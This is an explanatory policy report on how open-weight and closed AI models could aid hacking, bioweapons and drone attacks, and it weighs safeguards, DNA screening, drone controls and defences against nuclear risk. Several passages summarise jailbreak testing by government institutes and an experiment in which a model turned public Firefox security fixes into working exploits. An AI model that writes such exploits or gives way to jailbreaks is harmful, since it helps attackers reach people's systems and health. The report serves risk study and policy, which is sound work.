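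The American government's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, though much more often than American ones. CAISI didn't modify any model to remove its refusals, so a user could get at least this much help from GLM-5.2, and possibly more. Such safeguards might deter a casual user, but they are unlikely to stop anyone with some technical skill and a few days to work around them.

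Releasing weights also has benefits. Hospitals and companies can run a model without sending their data to its developer, and small security teams can use it to find flaws in their own software. Z.ai makes the security argument for GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit too.

### Falling costs

The cost of training the best models keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls as developers find more efficient methods and chips improve. According to Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) took about a fifth as much computation to train as the original GPT-4 (March 2023), yet it scored 146 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Grok 4 (July 2025) scored 147 and took perhaps 120 times as much computation as V3.2, though Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok speculative.

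DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, an earlier model in the same series, cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Aum Shinrikyo could have paid that amount many times over, but it would also have had to cover those other costs and recruit people able to do the work. For almost any terrorist group, downloading a model is far easier than training one.

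Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. The largest open-weight models still need data-centre chips. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and most private users would have to rent something similar or pay a company that hosts the model. A hosting company could in principle notice abuse, but nobody else would see what a person did with a model on a home computer. For a secretive group, the year it takes for an ability to reach consumer hardware may therefore matter more than the few months it takes to reach open weights.

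### Copying a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer then doesn't have to discover good solutions by trial and error or pay experts to write examples.

In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 to train a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Alpaca's answers looked impressive, but later that year Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained this way mostly copied the stronger model's style and closed little of the gap in factual accuracy.

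Companies have since tried distillation on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A White House memorandum in April said models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can seem comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that distilled models used to fall short of the originals but no longer consistently do, and cites the hacking ability of GLM-5.1.

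Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress comes from distillation, but it can't be all of it. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, a method that does not require a stronger model's answers. Stopping distillation would therefore probably lengthen the lag without making it permanent.

### Stolen weights

Theft could eliminate the lag, and a thief might get a model that its developer had never released. The known cases have been less serious. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked one of the French company's models. Neither was the most capable model of its time. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer,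 of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, but the case did not involve a frontier model's weights.

This record offers little reassurance, because a government that stole a frontier model would want to keep the theft quiet, and the developer might never find out. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and concluded that companies could not yet protect them against the most capable states. But such a theft would give the model to only one more government, which would have good reason not to share it. The danger to everyone else would be much greater if criminals stole the weights and published them.

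### Having a model and using it

Some armed groups already use closed AI models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, uses mostly closed models to plan attacks. The Russian drone programmers and the rocket builders in Yemen used Claude. But these cases don't show that armed groups prefer closed models, because Anthropic can monitor Claude for misuse, while nobody can monitor a model on a private server this way.

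An experiment by Epoch AI shows how much work can remain after someone obtains a model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users, and asked it to build an attack on the current version. It succeeded against all six versions from September 17 to October 26, for about $1,000 each, and no provider's safeguards interrupted it.

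Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, mostly because they first had to experiment and build a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Chrome and got no working attack. A real beginner might well have given up. But once somebody has done the preparation, others can reuse it, much as criminals reuse Artex. The same kind of research can also help defenders. The team told Mozilla about an unknown flaw that the most recent attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in October.

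### Why weapons spread unevenly

Political scientists were studying the gap between access and use long before AI became an issue. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Civilian demand also matters, because it lowers the cost to the military.

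Aircraft carriers require both heavy spending and organisational change. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but few navies have operated them well, because the ships are expensive and coordinating crews and aircraft takes years of practice. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but, in Horowitz's account, required less reorganisation. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group must change how it recruits, trains and justifies its violence. Established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while many newer groups did.

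Horowitz's theory seems to imply that AI models will spread easily, because they are cheap to use, civilian demand pays for their development, and a plotter can ask one for advice without reorganising anything. A group that wanted AI agents to run a long weapons project would have to change much more. It would need people who could divide up the work, check the results and recognise a bad answer, which novices in the laboratory often struggled to do. The theory therefore predicts that AI-assisted planning and simple hacking will spread well before AI-assisted weapons programmes, and this is roughly what has happened so far.

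Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a different reason for slow diffusion in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that modern weapons are so complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, contrary to the common assumption that globalisation and computer espionage have made it easier. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany was building comparable ships within a few years. China had far more foreign technology to draw on, and its hackers stole American designs, but it struggled for decades to match the American F-22 fighter. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service with Russian engines.

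The Gillis argue that a modern fighter is hard to copy because its thousands of parts affect one another in ways that engineers discover only by building and testing it. That experience stays with the teams who did the work, so stolen plans are not enough, as Khan's customers found with centrifuges. China has since fitted its own engines to the J-20, which suggests that a lack of experience is more likely to delay a determined state than to stop it.

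### Does AI weaken these obstacles?

The difficulty of imitation that the Gillis describe offers little protection when an AI model can be copied. Someone who steals the plans for a fighter jet still has to build it, but someone who steals a model's weights or downloads published ones has the finished product. They need suitable computers to run the model but don't have to repeat the research that produced it. Even developers who train their own models are months behind the frontier, not decades.

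Their argument applies better to the weapons people might make with AI. A model can explain a design, write software and suggest why a test failed, which may make up for some of the experience a new team lacks. It can't supply results from tests nobody has run, or a factory that makes reliable parts. As with nuclear programmes, AI would probably help most where engineers and factories already exist.

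Simple weapons are easier to copy than advanced ones. In a 2016 article, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that drone warfare would spread more slowly than many people expected, because advanced military drones need complex industries and support. This was reasonable for large, sophisticated drones, but cartels and rebels were already learning to use cheap ones. The difficulty of copying the best weapons is only partly reassuring, because someone who wants to kill many people can choose the weapon that is easiest to make.

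AI may weaken the organisational obstacle most in small, new groups. An army has to retrain thousands of people and fit a new tool into old procedures, while three plotters can build their plan around an AI model from the start. Horowitz's work on suicide bombing suggests that groups without settled habits adopt new methods more readily. The police are also likely to know least about such groups.

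## Can controls and defences offset wider access?

Governments can't count on finding every plot, because the police are likely to know least about small, new groups. But governments can still deny plotters something they need, such as a capable AI model, synthetic DNA or drone parts. These controls mainly lower the success rate of attacks, while defences such as vaccines can also limit the damage if an attack goes ahead.

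### Safeguards and vetting on closed models

Safeguards make a closed model harder to misuse, but skilled people can usually get past them. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks for every system it had tested, though finding them was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model and more than seven hours with another that came out six months later. A state could easily assign experts to the task for seven hours. A novice would probably give up or attract the developer's attention, unless somebody else had published a jailbreak that still worked.

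Controls have had mixed results in real cases of misuse. The rocket builders in Yemen and the hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state both got useful help from Claude despite its safeguards. Anthropic eventually detected both groups, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

Vetting lets a developer relax its safeguards for people with a legitimate need, as OpenAI does for approved security professionals. It should keep out most criminals, who would have to invent an employer or steal an approved user's account. It would not have kept out someone like Bruce Ivins, the army anthrax researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 letter attacks, because his job would have been a strong reason to approve him.

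Companies largely decide for themselves how much protection to promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own policy, but vague promises are hard to breach. The grades cover only written policies, so a company's actual safeguards could be much better or worse than its score suggests.

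### Limits on releasing open weights

A developer loses most of these controls once it publishes a model's weights. For that reason, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judges in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that even well-hardened safeguards on commercial models are not sufficient. The obvious remedy is to keep the weights of the most dangerous models private. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a tiered system in which a developer would release weights only with credible evidence that it could control the risks. Developers have no common standard for judging this, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licences are a poor substitute for withholding weights. Meta's licence forbids military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used one anyway.

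Limits on release work only if nearly every leading developer observes them. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would remove their American competitors but leave the Chinese models available. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would do more. In a set of Brookings essays, *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue discuss whether their countries could coordinate against such misuse. Neither country would gain from a pandemic started by terrorists, but both have companies that benefit from releasing their models.

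There is also a security case for open models, because defenders can keep using them whatever the developer later decides. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to earlier tools that automatically search software for flaws. These tools have far outperformed unaided humans for years. Although anyone could download them, they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

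Open weights also make power less concentrated. If only a few companies and governments could run the best models, they would decide who benefits. Concentrated power can also add to catastrophic risk, since a government with millions of autonomous drones is more likely to kill a million people than a cartel is. Özcan and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

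These arguments are convincing for most models. They are much weaker for a model that could guide a novice through making a contagious pathogen, because one misuse could kill millions and a closed service could give vetted scientists most of the same help. The decision is harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders want the same ability, and many of the organisations that most need protection are too small or obscure to get special access.

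### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most people would have to buy it. A supplier can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks help even if the attacker used an open-weight model, because the supplier doesn't need to know where the plan came from.

DNA screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. A new federal policy covers scientists with federal funding, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative urges Congress to extend it to all customers in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Harvard's Belfer Center warns that attackers can look for a weak supplier as long as private companies have no binding duty to verify customers, detect split-up orders, and report suspicious ones. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an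 inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks American rules could spread screening without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers.

The evidence on how well suppliers screen orders is discouraging. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless by themselves, but a good screening system should have stopped the orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030, and for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. The targets also cover companies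 that sell benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA without ordering it.

AI also makes screening harder, because protein-design software can propose a sequence that should work like a known toxin but looks different from anything on the list. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that researchers found screening programs missed some of these variants, then patched the gap. Defenders found the weakness first in that case, but the patch can't help where a supplier doesn't screen at all.

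A RAND report from August 2026, the main subject of ScholarPeer's article, proposes nine overlapping defences because no single one can stop every attacker. Restricting access to information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but states mostly have to be deterred. RAND also recommends that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies share warning signs. A strange chatbot conversation and a strange DNA order may each seem insignificant, but they are far more alarming if the same person is behind both.

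Overlapping controls are attractive because an attempt that gets past one may be stopped by another. In a hypothetical case where three controls each stop 70% of attempts independently, only about 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get through. If the attacker avoids one control by switching to an open-weight model, 9% get through. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because someone clever enough to get past one control is more likely to get past the next.

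### Drone parts and the talks in Geneva

Drone parts are harder to control than DNA because photographers, farmers and hobbyists buy them all the time. Russell, in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, accepts that nobody can stop targeting software from spreading or people from building a few autonomous drones at home. He expects such drones to raise the deaths in a typical atrocity from tens to hundreds. His proposals are meant to stop groups from acquiring thousands or millions of them. Manufacturers would check their customers and build in kill switches and geofencing software, which keeps drones out of certain areas. Intelligence agencies would watch for people who stockpile components. Russell also wants remotely piloted weapons to have no connection between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that new software alone could not make them autonomous.

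Bulk buying is probably the best thing to watch for, because a group can't easily disguise an order for 50,000 motors as a hobby purchase. But there is little evidence that controls on parts work well. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia, although Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia. Geofencing depends on manufacturers cooperating and on owners not modifying the software. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, stopped blocking flights over many restricted areas in the United States in January 2025 and now only warns the pilot.

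Governments are also considering rules for the weapons themselves. On November 21, 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to develop possible rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

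ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Russia and the United States both want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons, and campaigners blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners said that governments had given themselves two more years to talk. Since the US and Russia can each block an agreement, binding limits on the weapons they most want to build look unlikely by 2028.

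A treaty would not bind a cartel or terrorist group. Islamic State made chemical weapons long after nearly every government had banned them. But a treaty could still make weapons harder for such groups to get. The ban on chemical weapons led governments to destroy huge stockpiles and monitor industrial chemicals, which left less for anyone to steal or buy. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons would leave fewer finished weapons in the arsenals and factories where groups might obtain them. Russell points out that controls on civilian drones achieve little if a group can get a purpose-built weapon from a manufacturer. He cites the Turkish Kargu, which the UN says reached non-state actors and was used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo.

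### Does more investment favour attackers or defenders?

If controls only delay the spread of AI, safety depends increasingly on defence. AI can help both attackers and defenders, but *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that these effects often don't cancel out, even if both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. It compares defence to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good because attackers can go through the gap, so a complete wall can be worth far more than twice as much.

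One of their examples concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found but the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws. A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. With ten flaws and two units of effort on each side, the attacker finds two, the defender misses 80%, and the attacker can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days.

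| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes the same effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When there are ten flaws to find, growing investment helps the attacker until the defender finds five of them, then helps the defender. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker gains nothing from extra effort.

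An attacker may need only one flaw. To expect to find one, the attacker must invest 10 / (10 − D) units of effort, where D is the defender's investment. That is 1.1 units when the defender invests one, 2 units when the defender invests five, and 10 units when the defender invests nine. The attacker therefore needs slightly more effort than the defender in the first and last cases, but less than half as much in the middle one. If the defender invests more than nine, the attacker can no longer expect to find even one flaw.

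The pattern arises when a defender who fully covers a route can block it, and can eventually cover every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence fails the second condition. They use a simple model from the military literature in which each side fires the same number of missiles, each defensive missile has a 50% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten attacking missiles then produce five hits on average, and a thousand produce five hundred. A real defender can't solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

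### Patching before attackers find the flaws

In the zero-day model, better AI tools count as extra investment because they find more flaws for the same money. When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote, the best available study suggested that attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. In the model, that implies defenders were finding only a small share of the total, so more investment would have helped attackers. AI might quickly take defenders past the halfway point if they find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Defenders would also benefit if both sides used similar AI tools that found the same flaws.

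But in the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox exploited the gap between those two steps. Browsers update themselves, so this gap lasts days or weeks. A hospital scanner or power station controller can go without an update for years, because updating it would mean taking it out of service or because the manufacturer no longer supports it.

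The attacks of 2026 suggest that installing fixes is currently a bigger problem than finding flaws. The NCSC reported that none of the weaknesses in the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks were new, and the FortiGate attacker relied on weak passwords. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They consider AI companies' efforts, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but insufficient. AI may therefore make the best-defended software safer while neglected systems become easier to attack. The risk of catastrophe depends most on whether power companies end up with well-defended or neglected systems.

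### Detecting outbreaks and making vaccines

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work. According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues concluded that biology favours attackers. Moulange notes in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that four of the report's five asymmetries favour attackers, including the time a pathogen takes to spread.

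If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so detecting an outbreak a month earlier could mean a thousandth as many cases to deal with. Britain approved the first COVID-19 vaccine nearly eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and vaccine developers now hope to cut this to 100 days. If infections kept doubling every three days, 100 days would allow 33 doublings, enough to turn one case into more than eight billion. Real outbreaks slow down long before that as people become immune or avoid each other, but even a very fast vaccine cannot be the only defence against a fast-spreading pathogen.

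According to the Belfer Center, health systems often identify a threat only after it has started to spread. The center suggests wastewater monitoring, air sampling and broad genetic sequencing to shorten the delay. Sequencing can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for, which would be valuable against an engineered one. Early warning helps only if officials act on it, and in early 2020 many governments took weeks to act after the danger was public.

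Physical protection, such as respirators and filtered air, may be more promising than the attackers' general advantage suggests. RAND examined three severe scenarios involving airborne pathogens, including one in which the pathogen spreads widely before people have symptoms. It found physical defences plausible in all three and thought a single government could afford them, though it called for much more work on the analysis. The wall example shows why it helps that a good respirator works against nearly any airborne pathogen, whereas vaccine developers usually have to respond to each one separately. But a government must buy the respirators before the outbreak, and people must wear them properly.

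### Shooting down cheap drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that defences might eventually beat drone swarms, though they were far from certain. Unlike missiles, defensive drones can hover, coordinate and destroy several attacking drones in turn, so enough of them might cover the airspace around the site they protect.

The war in Ukraine has made drone defence cheaper relative to drone attack. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, too much to spend routinely on Russian Shahed drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Ukraine now shoots down many Shaheds with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. The cost comparison is less favourable against small attack drones, which can cost only a few hundred dollars. Jamming is cheaper per attack, but it doesn't cut off a drone that needs no control link. Nets and guns still work against such drones at short range.

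For civilians, the larger difficulty is the number of places that need protecting. A group with a thousand drones can send them all to one crowded place, but a government that wanted a thousand interceptors at each of a thousand such places would need a million. It could manage with fewer by moving interceptors to where an attack begins, but small drones launched from a nearby lorry would arrive within minutes. Good defences are therefore realistic for parliaments, power stations and large sporting events, but much less realistic for every market and train station. Defending the most prominent targets would encourage attackers to choose less protected ones, probably with smaller crowds, which would tend to reduce the deaths in each attack but not stop the attacks.

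### Preparing before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the months between a frontier model first gaining a dangerous ability and almost anyone being able to get it. Governments can learn from the best models what attackers will soon be able to do, and use the buffer to prepare. Toner suggests helping infrastructure companies rework their security, building the best AI into widely used defensive software, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring.

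Toner accepts that advanced AI could enable catastrophic attacks and that enough people would attempt them, but doubts that governments can restrict access indefinitely, because any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to achieve. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Governments could begin by guarding a few large facilities, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. A permanent limit on dangerous AI would likewise become steadily more invasive, leading towards the universal surveillance that Bostrom described, and some people would still evade it.

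Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had made a similar point, adding that limits on AI also obstruct useful work. Toner does support limited delays, since they lengthen the buffer. Forecasting an ability before any model has it also lengthens the buffer. If developers foresee a danger a year ahead and open-weight models take another six months to catch up, defenders have eighteen months to prepare.

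That may still be too short. AISI measured a lag of only four to seven months for hacking, while the hardest defences in RAND's biological plan would take more than four years to build. Eighteen months is long enough to fix widely used software or buy respirators, but not to replace the control systems of a national power grid. Toner acknowledges this problem, and also that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer.

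Governments may also waste the buffer period. In February 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that ability had begun. Nearly two years later, American law still doesn't require every private DNA supplier to screen its orders.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Kapoor and Narayanan go further than Toner in opposing restrictions. They argue that the main response to misuse should be resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In their view, nonproliferation depends on a single point of control, so one breakthrough that made powerful models cheap to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. To enforce nonproliferation properly, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even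 paid access to closed ones. Governments might then want similar powers over the next important technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. They also recall that the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

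The precedent is reassuring about software, where society could learn from its mistakes because the early attacks killed hardly anyone. The first attack with a contagious pathogen might kill a million people. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, and that governments can intervene at those points without controlling AI. This is true, but several of the measures they propose, such as better DNA screening and tracking access to dangerous materials, are also forms of nonproliferation, applied to DNA and materials instead of AI models.

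Resilience also requires competent work by legislators, agencies, hospitals and thousands of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for being good at this and has done little so far. A fair comparison would therefore judge both nonproliferation and resilience by how well governments would carry them out in practice. A few AI companies are much easier to regulate than every hospital and water utility in a country.

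In practice the two sides overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and Toner thinks that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. The remaining dispute is whether governments should keep some models from the public permanently. The case for this is strongest for a model that could help people make a contagious pathogen, because the defences would take years to build and a single failure could kill millions. Hacking tools have the weakest case, since defenders need them and rivals can copy them within months.

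## How does this risk compare with that of nuclear war?

A single failure could start a nuclear war that kills millions of people, a danger governments have lived with since the Cold War. People who warn about AI often compare its risks to those of nuclear war. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nuclear war is a useful benchmark because people have studied it for decades, but published estimates of the two risks often measure different things, which makes them hard to compare.

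### How many people a nuclear war could kill

*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the usable total roughly 130 above the previous year's estimate. The total number of warheads has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States have dismantled old warheads faster than states have deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects this trend to reverse.

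New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. China, which never joined it, has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

American war plans from the Cold War give some idea of the direct deaths in a large nuclear war. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites estimates of 60 million deaths in the Soviet Union under a 1955 plan and 285 million in the Soviet bloc and China under the 1962 plan. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths once planners included fallout in neighbouring countries.

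Famine could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the planet for years. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests would fall by 20–40% for five years after a war with 100 nuclear bombs, putting up to two billion people at risk of starvation. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled crops, fisheries and livestock together. They calculated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

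Scientists disagree about these famine estimates, mainly over how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 a team at the Los Alamos laboratory calculated that most of the soot from a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. If that team is right, a small nuclear war would be a regional disaster rather than a global one. The blast, fire and fallout from a large war would still do far more harm than is needed to count as a catastrophe.

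### How likely is a nuclear catastrophe?

In the largest survey of experts on this question, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. Spread evenly over about 20 years, the experts' figure is 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' is 0.05%.

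The participants typically spent about nine hours on their answers and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. They also forecast how particular events would change the risk. The median participant thought that a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk.

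Another method starts from near misses. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, took the Cuban missile crisis as the one crisis of its kind in about 50 years, which gives a rate of 2% a year. He guessed that such a crisis had a 10–50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that the first use had a 10–50% chance of leading to a full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures and then the high ones gives

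0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

or between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. That range contains both of the survey's medians, but the agreement is weaker than it looks, because Hellman's last two numbers are judgements too. He also left out every route to war other than a crisis like Cuba.

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) is much lower, but it is for a much worse outcome. He puts the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe, such as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, at 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He could consistently think that a war killing hundreds of millions of people is far more likely.

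Nobody can check these estimates against much experience. If the true risk of nuclear war were 0.5% a year, the world would have had a 67% chance of getting through the 81 years since Nagasaki without one. If it were 0.05%, the chance would have been 96%, so going this long without a nuclear war is unsurprising at either rate. Forecasters with excellent records can also disagree widely. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight such forecasters who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

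### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The most quoted forecast of the risk from AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The forecast is often quoted without this condition. Most participants did not expect AI to meet it until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

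A later study by the same institute makes it doubtful that the experts' real forecast is now 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned the results of the Active Site trial of laboratory novices. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three central tasks, but about 5% did. Among the 65 people who answered both times, the median forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

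The starting figure of 0.3% is more informative than the small drop. Active Site approached the institute about the survey in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. If a high score on that test multiplied the risk by five, the second group should have started near 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it suggests that the first group put too much weight on a written test. The second group's definition was, if anything, easier to satisfy, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. That definition included accidents such as laboratory leaks, so the 0.2% is not a forecast of deliberate attacks alone.

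Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first round of the second study, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Most forecasters agreed, however, that practical help would matter. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. They expected the success rate with AI to reach only 11% by 2030, which could easily be too low, given how far the first group underestimated the speed of AI progress.

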